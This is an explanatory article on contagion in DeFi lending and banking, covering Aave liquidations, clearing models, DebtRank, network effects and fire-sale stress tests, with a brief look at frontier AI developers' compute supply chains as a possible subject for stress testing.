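# Contagion in DeFi lending, and whether bank stress tests can be applied to frontier AI developers

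## How DeFi lending, bank stress tests and AI supply chains work

In finance, contagion is the spread of losses, withdrawals or failures from one firm to others through the links between them. Economists built most of their models of contagion for banks, because banks lend to one another, own similar assets and depend on depositors who can withdraw their money at short notice. Central banks use some of these models in stress tests, which calculate whether firms would survive a specified bad scenario.

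Contagion also happens in decentralised finance (DeFi), which is newer and much smaller than banking. A DeFi lending protocol is a set of programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The programs pool deposits and lend them against collateral, with no bank in between. Because these protocols share collateral, price feeds and depositors, trouble in one can spread to others. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are not lenders, but they too rely on a few common suppliers and have signed very large contracts with them. The questions here are which parts of a bank stress test still work when applied to a handful of AI developers, and what changes when those developers have no lender of last resort. A lender of last resort is an institution, usually a central bank, that lends to solvent firms in a panic when nobody else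 will.

### Systemic risk, concentration and interconnection

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads until the system stops functioning. Economists have never agreed on a single definition. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2025) reviews about ten. Some focus on many institutions failing at once, others on one failure causing the next. The difference matters to modellers because a single shock can cause many unconnected firms to fail, while a chain of failures requires links between firms.

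Regulators often start from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20 governments. It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to some or all of the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. A crash in an asset's price does not count by itself, however much its owners lose, but it does count if it weakens banks so much that they lend less. Most DeFi crises would probably not meet this definition. All of DeFi held $87.8 billion on 26 October 2026, about as much as one regional American bank, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Drops 1.8% as Weekly Changes Split Across Major Protocols* (2026). A looser definition of systemic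 risk, as the risk that a system stops doing its job, is more useful for comparing banks with things that are not banks.

Concentration is the degree to which a system relies on a few firms, assets or suppliers. For example, a town might have two banks, one of which holds 90% of the deposits and owes the other nothing. If the big bank fails, most of the town loses its bank, but the small bank loses no money. Interconnection means links through which one party's loss or failure reaches another. For example, a town might have ten banks of equal size, each of which has lent heavily to the next. None of them matters much alone, but if any one fails, the bank that lent to it loses money.

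The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for which the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) gives a score of 1,000 for ten equal firms. American competition authorities treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so four firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent score 5,200, twice the score in the Justice Department's example.

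The town with two banks scores 8,200, while the ten banks that lend to each other score 1,000. The ten banks would have the same score without those loans, because the formula does not include what banks owe each other. A low score is therefore not evidence that a system is safe from contagion.

### One DeFi loan, from deposit to liquidation

Aave is the largest DeFi lending protocol. On 10 November 2026 its markets held about $16.4 billion of assets and had $11.9 billion of loans outstanding, according to EconoTimes' *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026). Depositors fund these loans. A depositor might put in USDC, a stablecoin (a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar), and get a receipt token that earns interest and carries the right to take the deposit back. *Measuring DeFi Risk* (Bertomeu, Martin and Sall, 2026) contrasts this with a bank, where the depositor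 has a claim on the bank and the bank has a separate claim on the borrower. In DeFi there is no bank in between, and the unborrowed coins and borrowers' collateral back the depositor's token.

A program cannot interview a borrower or judge a business plan, so every borrower has to post collateral worth more than the loan, such as $30,000 to borrow $20,000. Many borrowers accept this because they want to keep the collateral or own more of it. Bertomeu and colleagues describe traders who borrow stablecoins, exchange them for ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and deposit that ether as further collateral, which multiplies their bet on its price.

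Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ETH at $3,000 each and borrows 20,000 USDC. The safety of the loan comes down to one number, the health factor:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

Aave's token holders vote on the liquidation threshold for each type of collateral. A loan's health factor is the value of its collateral multiplied by this threshold and divided by the debt. If it falls below 1, the collateral can be liquidated, or forcibly sold. With a threshold of 0.80, the figure used in the worked example on Aave's *Health Factor* page, a $20,000 loan backed by 10 ether worth $30,000 has a health factor of 30,000 × 0.80 ÷ 20,000 = 1.2. Liquidation becomes possible if the price of ether falls by more than a sixth, from $3,000 to below $2,500.

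Aave relies on outside liquidators. Anyone can act as one, but in practice they are traders whose automated programs race each other. The winner repays part of the debt and takes collateral of the same value plus a bonus. Suppose the bonus is 5% (it differs by asset) and ether falls to $2,450. The health factor is then 0.98, which lets a liquidator repay up to half the debt. The liquidator repays $10,000 and receives $10,500 of ether, about 4.29 ETH. The borrower loses the $500 bonus and now owes $10,000 against $14,000 of collateral, which brings the health factor back up to 1.12.

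The same loan looks like this at other prices, if no liquidator has acted earlier:

| Price of ether | Health factor | State of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 1.20 | Safe |
| $2,500 | 1.00 | Any further fall allows liquidation |
| $2,450 | 0.98 | Liquidators may repay up to half the debt |
| $2,375 | 0.95 | Liquidators may repay all of it |
| $2,100 | 0.84 | The collateral just covers the debt plus the bonus |
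| $1,900 | 0.76 | After the sale of all the collateral, about $1,905 remains unpaid |

Once the price falls to $2,100, losses can begin to extend beyond the borrower to depositors. Bertomeu and colleagues derive a general formula for this price, which is debt × (1 + bonus) ÷ units of collateral, or 21,000 ÷ 10 here. A partial liquidation raises the health factor when the price is above this level and lowers it when the price is below, because each dollar repaid removes $1.05 of collateral and the borrower then has less than $1.05 of collateral per dollar of debt. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) describes the same outcome, a series of liquidations that leaves some debt unpaid. Depositors therefore have a 16% cushion as the price falls from $2,500 to $2,100, but it protects them only if liquidators act before the price drops below $2,100.

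Bertomeu and colleagues apply this arithmetic to whole protocols. They treat all borrowers as one and calculate the fraction of today's level at which liquidation would start if prices fell, and the fraction below which the collateral would no longer cover the debt. For the loan above, these are 0.83 and 0.70. For Aave and Compound, another large protocol, they found that the combined borrower was already past the point of liquidation at the peak in June and July 2021, and that a further fall of about 35% would have caused losses for depositors. These figures are now old, and an average borrower can look safe while many actual borrowers are close to liquidation.

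### Price oracles and bad debt

The health factor depends on a price, but a program on a blockchain cannot look up prices outside it. The protocol instead gets the collateral's price from a data feed called an oracle. BIS's *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (2023) points out that oracles can bring trusted parties back into a system designed to work without them. On Aave, token holders choose the oracle for each asset. Some are feeds from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from several sources. Others cap the price of a token that should track another asset, to make manipulation harder. An update from any type of oracle can immediately make loans eligible for liquidation, as *Signals and Spoils* (2026) explains.

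In March 2026, a mismatch between two settings made one of those ceilings too low, so Aave undervalued wstETH, a token that represents staked ether, by about 2.85%. Liquidators took roughly $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts even though the market had not moved, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). This small error was enough to trigger liquidations because the borrowers had used a setting that permits very thin margins when collateral and debt normally move together. Chaos Labs, then Aave's main risk manager, reported in its *Post-Mortem* that the liquidators gained about 499 ETH and that the protocol had no bad debt.

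Bad debt is a loan whose collateral is worth less than the borrower owes. The borrower has a strong incentive not to repay, and the lenders generally know only a wallet address. On Aave, the DAO, the organisation of token holders, covers losses first, up to a fixed amount for each asset. Further losses fall on people who have staked deposits in a scheme called Umbrella, which pays them extra in return for the risk that the protocol will destroy part of their stake. LlamaRisk (2025), a risk adviser partly funded by the DAO, gives the example of a shortfall of 150,000 in GHO, Aave's own stablecoin. The DAO pays the first 100,000 and the stakers lose the other 50,000.

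This cover is limited because each fund protects only one asset, many assets had no fund, and the USDC fund held about $93 million in December 2025. A loss larger than the fund falls on ordinary depositors unless someone volunteers to pay it. Depositors who withdraw early get their money back in full as long as the pool has coins, so the loss falls on those who remain. Depositors who understand this will want to withdraw early.

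An oracle price that is too high can also hide bad debt. LlamaRisk describes a stablecoin that has lost part of its backing while the oracle still values it at a dollar. The loans against it are bad, but until the DAO switches to an oracle with the true price, the accounts record no shortfall and Umbrella pays nothing.

Lending losses can be small even when prices fall sharply. During the crypto crash of 10 October 2025, liquidators closed about $180 million of loans on Aave and left about $500,000 of bad debt, according to a proposal to the DAO on Goverland, a site for governance votes. The bad debt was under 0.3% of the loans closed, and most of it was in two minor tokens. This is decent evidence that liquidation works when oracle prices are correct and collateral is easy to sell, but little evidence of how it works when either condition fails.

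### Utilisation

Depositors can be unable to withdraw their money even if every loan is good. On Aave, they can withdraw only what nobody has borrowed. If a pool has $100 million of deposits and $80 million of loans, its utilisation (the share of deposits out on loan) is 80%, and $20 million is available to withdraw. If some depositors take out that $20 million, the remaining $80 million of deposits is all on loan. Utilisation has then reached 100% without any new borrowing, and the other depositors have to wait for repayments or new deposits.

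Interest rates are the main defence. The borrowing rate rises with utilisation, steeply when utilisation is high, which encourages borrowers to repay and outsiders to deposit. Ignoring fees, depositors earn the borrowing rate times utilisation, so at 80% utilisation and a 5% borrowing rate they earn 4%. Depositors therefore earn more when it is harder to withdraw, a tension that Aave's *Historical Utilisation* page acknowledges. High rates take time to work and may have no effect on a borrower who has decided never to repay.

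### A bank's balance sheet and the parts of a stress test

A depositor in a fully borrowed pool has a different problem from a depositor in a pool full of bad debt, and banking has long distinguished between the two. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, of which $10 million is cash and $90 million is loans that customers will repay over many years. It owes its depositors $92 million. The remaining $8 million is its capital, which belongs to the shareholders. Capital is the amount by which assets exceed debts, not a separate store of cash, and it shrinks by a dollar for each dollar the bank loses.

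A bank is illiquid when it cannot pay what is due now, and insolvent when its assets are worth less than its debts. If depositors ask for $25 million tomorrow, this bank will be illiquid even if all its loans are sound. If instead $10 million of its loans turn out to be worthless, it will have $90 million of assets against $92 million of deposits. It will then be insolvent, though its cash may let it keep paying withdrawals for months.

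Illiquidity can turn into insolvency. To meet the $25 million, the bank uses up its cash and must raise another $15 million by selling loans. If buyers in a rushed sale pay only 60 cents on the dollar, the bank must sell $25 million of loans, and the $10 million loss exceeds its capital. A central bank can prevent this by lending the $15 million against the loans. Lending cannot repair the bank with the worthless loans, because a new loan adds as much debt as cash. In DeFi terms, a pool at 100% utilisation is illiquid, and a pool whose bad debt exceeds its cover is insolvent. Aufiero and colleagues point out that DeFi has no central bank for either case.

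A stress test has four parts: a scenario, a loss model, a buffer and a consequence. For the same bank, the scenario might be a recession in which house prices fall by a third. The loss model estimates how much the bank would lose in that recession. If it predicts that 5% of the loans will default and the bank will recover nothing from them, the loss is $4.5 million. The buffer that absorbs this loss is the bank's capital, which drops from $8 million to $3.5 million, or 3.7% of the remaining assets. If the minimum is 4%, the bank has failed the test, and the consequence may be that its supervisor stops it from paying dividends or orders it to raise more capital.

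The buffer depends on the scenario. In a test of mass withdrawals, it is cash and whatever the bank can sell quickly, so a bank with plenty of capital can still fail the test. For a DeFi pool, the scenario could be a 40% fall in ether within a day, the loss model would be the liquidation rules, and the buffer would be the surplus collateral and then Umbrella. The consequence is harder to specify because the DAO can vote to tighten its thresholds after a bad result, but no supervisor can force it to.

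A test of this kind examines each bank separately. To study contagion, supervisors also need clearing models, which calculate who can still pay whom after a default, and system-wide stress tests, which include the effects of firms' reactions on one another. IMF, BIS and FSB staff recommended stress tests and network analysis in 2009, but warned that regulators often lacked the data and that measurements from calm markets might be of limited use in a crisis.

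### What a frontier AI developer buys

A frontier AI developer mostly buys compute, the chips and data centres it uses to train its models and run them for customers. Google designs its own chips and owns many data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, several of which also build AI models and compete with the developers they supply. These deals can last for years, and some are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. The cloud companies buy chips from designers such as Nvidia, which pay the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the most advanced ones. The cloud companies also need memory makers, builders, electricity companies and banks.

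Developers also need money from investors, some of whom sell them chips or computing time. They buy training data, the work of people who write and grade examples, and ordinary business software. They are also suppliers, because many other companies build products on their models. The industry's reliance on TSMC is an example of concentration. A take-or-pay contract is an example of interconnection, because if the developer cannot pay, the cloud company is left with an expensive data centre and perhaps with the debt it took on to build it. A developer's buffers are its cash and any spare computing capacity, which do not substitute for each other very well. For example, a developer with enough cash may still be unable to buy chips during a shortage.

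## How a default spreads from bank to bank

Economists say a default cascade occurs when one firm's failure to pay makes its creditors fail in turn. If an AI developer could not pay its cloud company, whether the default spread further would depend on what the cloud company owed others and how much capital it had.

Cascades are hard to calculate because banks often owe one another money in circles. The amount bank A can pay may depend on what bank C pays it, which depends on what bank B pays C, which depends on what A pays B. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved this by calculating all the payments at once. Central banks have since built models inspired by theirs into stress tests, according to *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (2025).

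### The Eisenberg–Noe clearing model

The model needs two sets of figures. One is the liabilities matrix, a table of what each bank owes to each of the others. The other is each bank's outside assets, such as cash, securities and mortgages, which do not depend on other banks in the network. Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and C owes A 40. With a row for each debtor and a column for each creditor, A's row of the matrix is 0, 100, 0. The three balance sheets look like this, with equity as another word for capital:

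| Bank | Outside assets | Claim on another bank | Debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The payments have to satisfy one equation:

p = min(p̄, Πᵀp + e)

Here p̄ lists what each bank owes in total, e lists its outside assets, and p lists what it actually pays. Π is the liabilities matrix with each row divided by that bank's total debt, so each row gives the share of that bank's payments going to each creditor. Πᵀ is Π with its rows and columns swapped, and Πᵀp lists what each bank receives from the others. Every bank pays what it owes or everything it has, whichever is smaller. If it falls short, its creditors share the shortfall in proportion to their claims and its shareholders get nothing.

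A clearing vector is a list of payments that satisfies the equation for all banks at once. Eisenberg and Noe proved that there is always at least one, and that under mild conditions there is only one. To include depositors, modelers usually add a fictitious bank with no cash of its own and treat debts to outsiders as debts to it, as *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) describes.

To find the clearing vector, Eisenberg and Noe first assume that every bank pays in full, then look for banks that could not. Suppose A's outside assets fall by 30, from 70 to 40. If C pays its 40, A has 80 and cannot pay 100, so A fails. B and C still appear solvent because this round assumes that A pays B in full. In the second round A pays only 80, which leaves B with 85 against a debt of 100, so B fails as well. In the third round B pays 85 and C still has more than enough to pay its 40, so the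 procedure stops with payments of 80 from A, 85 from B and 40 from C.

When failed banks owe one another money, each round requires solving a set of linear equations, but the procedure never needs more rounds than there are banks, as *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (2016) notes. The rounds also distinguish banks that fail because of their own losses from those that fail because other banks did. A fails in the first round and B in the second, although B's own investments have lost nothing.

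### Bankruptcy costs

A and B lose all their equity, 10 and 5, and C's falls by 15, from 60 to 45. These losses add up to 30, the same as A's initial loss. One bank's debt is another bank's asset, so the debts cancel out across the three banks and their total equity equals their total outside assets, which are 75 before the loss and 45 after it. If depositors were in the network, they might bear part of the 30, but the total would not change. In this model, the links between banks affect who bears the loss but not its total size.

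A cascade costs more than the original loss only if something destroys value along the way. Bankruptcy itself can do this, since lawyers charge fees, creditors wait for their money and a failing bank may have to call in good loans. Rogers and Veraart (2013) added such costs to the model in *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network*.

Suppose that every failed bank loses half of its assets, including whatever other banks pay it. After the same loss of 30, A has 80 but can pay only 40. B then has 45 and pays 22.5. C now has 22.5 against a debt of 40, so it fails too and pays A 11.25. A expected 40 from C, so it must pay B less than before. Repeating the calculation around the circle brings the payments to about 23.6 from A, 14.3 from B and 7.1 from C.

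| | Before the loss | After it, no bankruptcy costs | After it, half of failed banks' assets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 100 | 80 | 23.6 |
| B pays | 100 | 85 | 14.3 |
| C pays | 40 | 40 | 7.1 |
| Total equity | 75 | 45 | 0 |

The loss of 30 has wiped out 75 of equity, and bankruptcy costs account for the other 45. The example is exaggerated because in a closed circle, whatever one failed bank pays goes to another failed bank, which loses half of it again. Real banks owe most of their debts to depositors and other outsiders, so most of what they pay leaves the circle.

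Rogers and Veraart also found that bankruptcy costs can allow more than one clearing vector. The three banks in the example have two, even before A loses anything. In one, all three pay in full, and in the other, all three fail and pay about 40.7, 22.9 and 11.4, because each failure leaves the next bank unable to pay in full. The procedure that starts from full payment finds the vector with the highest payments, so a stress test based on it will show the mildest cascade that the balance sheets allow.

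Rogers and Veraart go on to study how bankruptcy costs also give healthy banks a reason to rescue failing ones. A is 20 short after its loss. If C gave A the 20, everyone would pay in full and C would keep 40 of its 60 in equity instead of losing it all. Without bankruptcy costs, C would be better off letting A and B fail, because it would keep 45.

### DebtRank and losses before default

In both of these models, a bank's creditors lose nothing until it fails. In practice, a loan to a bank loses value as soon as people doubt that the bank will repay it, and a lender that values its assets at market prices has to record the loss at once. These losses can be larger than those from failures. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated that about two thirds of the losses that banks attributed to their counterparties' credit risk in the 2007–2009 crisis came from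 falls in market value, and only a third from defaults (cited in Glasserman and Young, 2013, *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*).

DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, models how distress spreads between banks before default. It measures a bank's distress as the fraction of its equity that it has lost, from 0 to 1. When a borrower's distress rises, each lender writes down its claim by the same fraction. For example, if a borrower loses 30% of its equity, a lender with a claim of 10 on it writes off 3. If the lender has equity of 20, this is a 15% loss, and its own creditors write down their claims by 15%. In the original version, each bank passes on distress only once, so that losses do not circulate forever. A bank's DebtRank is the share of the system's value that its distress would put at risk, excluding the initial loss.

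DebtRank's rule produces large losses when banks have little equity. Suppose A in the three-bank example loses 1 instead of 30. In the Eisenberg–Noe model, A can still pay its debts of 100 in full because it has 109. Under DebtRank, A has lost 10% of its equity, so B writes 10 off its claim of 100 and has no equity left. C then writes off its whole claim on B and has no equity left either. It is hard to believe that a loss of 1 would do this. DebtRank is probably more useful for ranking banks by the damage they could cause if they got into trouble than for predicting how much anyone would lose.

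Glasserman and Young propose a milder rule, in which a bank's debts start to lose value only when its assets exceed what it owes by less than a certain margin. With a margin of 5%, A's creditors would not react until A's assets fell below 105. They would ignore a loss of 1 but mark down their claims after a loss of 8, even though A could still pay everyone. The margin is hard to choose because it depends on how nervous lenders are, and it is likely to be widest in a crisis.

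### When links help and when they harm

Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale argued in 2000 that more links between banks make the system safer, because more creditors then share a failed bank's losses and each loses less. Other economists argued that more links give losses more routes to spread. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that whether more links make the system safer can depend on the size of the initial loss.

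The banks in their model are all alike, and depositors and other outside creditors have first claim on each bank's money, ahead of other banks. Suppose there are ten banks. Each has 50 coming in from its investments and owes 48 to outsiders, and it has claims of 100 on other banks and debts of 100 to them. Each bank therefore has a surplus of 2, and the system has a surplus of 20. One bank then loses part of its income. The number of banks that fail, including that one, is:

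| Who lends to whom | Loss of 15 | Loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A ring, in which each bank owes everything to the next | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank owes the nine others equally | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each group | 5 | 5 |

If each bank has a surplus of 2 and the first bank loses 15, it is 13 short. If it owes nine other banks equal amounts, each of them loses about 1.4, which is less than its surplus, and none of them fails. If the banks instead form a ring, in which each owes only the next, the second bank takes the whole loss of 13, absorbs 2 and passes on 11. The loss shrinks by 2 at each bank, and six banks besides the first fail before it runs out.

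A loss of 30 is larger than the surplus of the whole system, so spreading it across all the banks makes them all default. This total surplus is the threshold, written in the paper as n(a − v), where n is the number of banks, a is a bank's income and v is what it owes to outsiders. If several banks suffer the same loss at once, the threshold for each loss is the total surplus divided by the number of banks hit. A densely connected system that easily survives one bank's loss may therefore collapse when three banks each lose that amount.

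The two separate groups limit the large loss to five banks, but in this example the stricken bank's outside creditors lose 20, compared with 10 when all ten banks are connected. Acemoglu and colleagues judge a network by how many banks fail, because each failure wastes that bank's long-term investments, so they count the separate groups as safer. A government that had insured the deposits might disagree, because it would have to cover depositors' losses.

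The sharp switch depends on strong assumptions, including that a bank recovers nothing by selling its long-term investments early. If it can recover something, there is a middle range of losses in which the fully connected system does better than the ring but may do worse than separate groups. The debts between banks also have to be large enough for losses to spread. Acemoglu and colleagues show that increasing all these debts by the same factor makes the system more fragile, whatever its shape.

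In less tidy networks, contagion depends on each bank's "harmonic distance" to the bank in trouble. The distance from bank i to bank j is 1 plus the average distance to j of the banks that owe i money, weighted by how much they owe. It is short if i has many large claims that lead back to j, directly or through other banks. After a large enough loss at j, every bank within a certain distance of it fails. The most dangerous bank is therefore the one closest to all the others by this measure, which may not be the most central bank by the usual measures of network centrality.

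Real banks also differ widely. Aufiero and colleagues report that interbank networks typically have a few highly connected hubs and many banks with few links. Glasserman and Young show that a failing bank is most dangerous when it is large, has little equity relative to its assets, and owes a large share of its debts to other banks. They combine these three factors in a contagion index, which is roughly the amount the bank has borrowed from other banks. If the combined equity of a group of banks is larger than the index, the bank's failure cannot bring down the whole group through unpaid debts alone.

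In one of their examples, a bank at the center of the network has outside assets of 150 and equity of 10. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four smaller banks, which have equity of 5 each. Its index is 40, which exceeds the four banks' combined equity of 20, so its failure could bring down all four. But it would have to lose more than 80, over half of its assets, for that to happen, because outsiders bear five sevenths of any shortfall.

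This result depends on banks differing in size. Glasserman and Young prove that if all banks hold the same amount of outside assets, one bank's failure is less likely to bring down a given group of other banks than separate losses at those banks are. This holds for a wide range of loss distributions and any pattern of loans. Concentration and interconnection are therefore more dangerous together, and the most worrying case is a very large bank that has borrowed heavily from the others.

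### How large default cascades are in practice

Researchers have often simulated default cascades with data on real banks. They take a matrix of actual or estimated loans between banks, make one bank fail, assume that its creditors recover a fixed share of their money, and count how many other banks fail. Craig Furfine did this in 2003 with overnight loans between American banks. Glasserman and Young cite his study as one of several that found that losses on interbank loans rarely set off a large cascade. Christian Upper surveyed these simulations in 2011 and concluded that such cascades are unlikely but could bring down a substantial part of a banking system.

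Glasserman and Young reach a similar conclusion without needing to know who lends to whom. They compare a banking system with an otherwise identical one in which the banks have no debts to each other, and calculate the most that the links could add to expected losses. If each bank has the same probability δ of losing more than its equity on its own investments, the upper limit is:

extra expected loss = δ ÷ (1 − β)

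Here β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other banks. The formula works because losses on debts owed to outsiders leave the network. In data on 50 large European banks from the 2011 stress tests, the average share was 14.9% and the largest about 43%. With δ at 1% and β at 43%, the links add at most 0.01 ÷ 0.57, or 1.75%. This limit is loose because it counts every unpaid debt between banks as a new loss. Counted that way, the loss in the first version of the three-bank example would be 65 (the original 30, plus 20 that A fails to pay and 15 that B fails to pay), although shareholders lost only 30.

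Large bankruptcy costs raise the limit to 4.2%. This is low compared with the example in which a loss of 30 grew to 75, mainly because real banks owe so much to outsiders. The two calculations also treat bankruptcy differently. Rogers and Veraart's costs are a share of all the failed bank's assets, while Glasserman and Young's are 50 cents per dollar of its shortfall. A bank that fails by a small margin therefore does far less damage under Glasserman and Young's rule. If that rule applied to the three banks, A would fall 30 short instead of 20, B would fall 37.5 short, and C would survive. The total loss would be 52.5 instead of 75.

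These results offer only limited reassurance. The 1.75% limit assumes a 1% chance of failure, which may be reasonable in normal times but not in a crisis. At 10%, the same formula gives 17.5%. The proof also excludes loss distributions with very heavy tails, in which extreme losses are relatively common. It covers only average losses, which can stay low even if a rare cascade is disastrous. In Gai and Kapadia's model (*Contagion in Financial Networks*, 2008), contagion was very unlikely but could spread extremely widely. They warned that a system's record of surviving large shocks may be a poor guide to how it will handle the next one.

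The simulations also often lack data on which banks lent to which. Researchers may know only how much each bank has lent to other banks in total, so many assume that it spread its loans as evenly as the totals allow. In the ten-bank example, spreading the loans evenly reduces the number of failures from seven to one when the loss is 15. A simulation that assumes even spreading could easily miss a cascade that the real loans would produce.

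Cascading defaults are rare in traditional finance, and Aufiero and colleagues give as a reason that governments and central banks usually step in before a cascade can run its course. If rescues partly explain why cascades are rare, the historical record is also weak evidence about a system in which nobody would step in.

The most important objection to the simulations is that they leave out most of what frightened banks do. Such banks refuse to renew loans, hoard cash and sell assets in a hurry, and these sales can lower the value of assets held by banks with no link to the one that failed. Upper considered the lack of realistic behaviour a serious weakness. Glasserman and Young think unpaid debts alone are unlikely to cause a large crisis, and they expect falling confidence to do much more damage than a chain of defaults.

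## How forced selling spreads losses, and how supervisors test for it

A fire sale is forced selling that lowers the price of an asset. If two banks own the same asset and one has to sell in a hurry, the other must value its holdings at the lower price, even if neither bank owes the other anything. That loss may force the second bank to sell too, which lowers the price again.

### The leverage-targeting model

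Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *Vulnerable Banks*, built a simple model of fire sales. Their main assumption is that each bank tries to keep its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its equity, at a fixed target. A loss reduces equity by a larger proportion than it reduces assets, so leverage rises. To bring it back down, the bank sells assets and repays debt with the money. The amount it has to sell is:

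sale = loss × (debt ÷ equity)

Suppose two banks each have assets of 100, all in the same bond, and equity of 10. Each has debt of 90 and leverage of 10. If the bond's price falls by 1%, each bank loses 1, leaving it with assets of 99, equity of 9 and leverage of 11. To bring its leverage back to 10, each bank must cut its assets to 90 by selling 9.

Together the banks sell 18. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%, the price falls by another 1.8%, and each bank loses 1.62 on the 90 it still holds. This second loss is larger than the first. It also pushes leverage back above the target, so the banks have to sell again:

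| | Fall in price | Loss per bank | Equity left | Next sale per bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial shock | 1.0% | 1.00 | 9.00 | 9.0 |
| After the first sales | 1.8% | 1.62 | 7.38 | 14.6 |
| After the second sales | 2.9% | 2.15 | 5.23 | 19.4 |
| After the third sales | 3.9% | 2.03 | 3.20 | 18.2 |
| Total once selling stops | about 15% | 8.56 | 1.44 | none |

A 1% fall has become a 15% fall and destroyed most of both banks' equity. With only one bank in the market, the first sale would lower the price by 0.9% and cost that bank 0.81, which is less than the initial loss. Losses are larger with two banks because each loses money from the other's sales as well as its own.

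Forced selling can also spread a loss that initially hits only one bank. If bank A alone loses 1, say from a fine, it still sells 9 and the price still falls by 0.9%. Bank B then loses 0.9, although it has no dealings with A.

Greenwood and colleagues applied the model to European banks in 2010 and 2011, when investors feared that several eurozone governments would default. They simulated a 50% fall in the value of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt, which would have cost the banks €343 billion before any fire sales. Share prices tended to fall more in those years for the banks that the model ranked as most vulnerable. This supports the model, but not very strongly, because shares in a bank with a lot of Greek debt would probably have fallen anyway.

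In the model, limits on the size of banks did little to reduce the losses, while fairly modest injections of capital helped a lot if they went to the banks whose sales would do the most damage to others. Policies aimed at limiting spillovers between banks always worked better in the model than policies aimed at keeping individual banks solvent. A government with limited money may therefore do better to support a bank in no immediate danger of failing than to support the weakest one.

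### Selling only when a limit is reached

It is not obvious that a bank with plenty of capital would sell 9% of its assets after a 1% fall in prices. The evidence for leverage targets comes mostly from quarterly data, in which banks' debts and assets tend to rise and fall together. Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, doubt that a bank would enforce such a target within days of a shock, when selling is most expensive. In their model, a bank sells only if a loss pushes its leverage above a regulatory maximum. It then sells enough to get slightly below the maximum. The loss it can take before it has to sell is:

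threshold = equity × (maximum leverage − current leverage) ÷ (maximum leverage − 1)

Their main tests use a maximum of 33, which matches the international rule that a bank's capital must be at least about 3% of its assets. For the two banks above, the threshold is 10 × (33 − 10) ÷ 32, or about 7.2. The two models give very different first sales:

| Initial fall in price | First sale per bank, with a leverage target of 10 | First sale per bank, with a leverage limit of 33 |
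|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 0 |
| 7% | 63 | 0 |
| 7.5% | 67.5 | 14.1 |

Under Cont and Schaanning's rule, a difference of half a percentage point in the initial price fall can determine whether both banks survive or fail. After a fall of 7%, neither bank sells anything, and each still has equity of 3. After a fall of 7.5%, each sells about 14, which lowers the price by another 2.8% and reduces each bank's equity from 2.5 to 0.3. Both banks then have to sell most of what they have left, and they become insolvent.

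Real banks cannot sell everything they own. Cont and Schaanning assume that banks can sell bonds within a few weeks, but not mortgages or other ordinary loans. A bank can therefore run out of things to sell while its assets still exceed its debts. In their simulations, this illiquidity caused most failures after moderate shocks, while insolvency caused most after extreme ones.

Cont and Schaanning tested the model on 90 European banks, using data from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator. In one scenario, banks took losses on Spanish mortgages and commercial property. Once these exceeded 4–5% of the value of the loans, fire sales became important and could account for up to 80% of total losses. They estimated that a reasonably severe official test of Spanish property would assume losses of 4–10%, so the threshold was within the range that supervisors might consider.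 In another scenario, losses on commercial property in Eastern Europe set off no fire sales.

With leverage targets instead of limits, the same banks lost more than 30% of their equity to fire sales almost regardless of the size of the initial shock. This is a good reason to prefer the threshold model for small shocks.

Fire sales can also give a bank what Cont and Schaanning call an indirect exposure. A German bank that has never lent in Spain could lose money because of losses on Spanish mortgages if Spanish banks responded by selling Italian government bonds that the German bank also owned. Many pairs of banks in the data had no assets in common, but every pair was linked through at least one other bank. Supervisors sometimes try to account for fire sales by making the initial shock larger. This can produce the right total loss, but it assigns the losses to the wrong banks, because the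 larger shock still affects only banks that own the asset in the scenario.

All these results depend on how far sales move prices. Both groups of economists divide the amount sold by a number called market depth to get the fall in price. Greenwood and colleagues used the same depth for every asset, €10 trillion, so that selling €10 billion of anything lowers its price by 0.1%. Cont and Schaanning estimated it separately for each asset:

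market depth = 0.4 × (average daily trading ÷ daily volatility) × √(days available to sell)

An asset is deep if people trade a lot of it and its price is usually stable. Depth also depends on how long sellers have, and doubles if they have four times as long. Selling €10 billion over 20 days would lower the price of US government bonds by about 0.002%, Italian bonds by 0.05% and Portuguese bonds by 0.6%. When Cont and Schaanning varied the time available from 1 to 100 days, the results ranged from modest losses to the failure of every bank.

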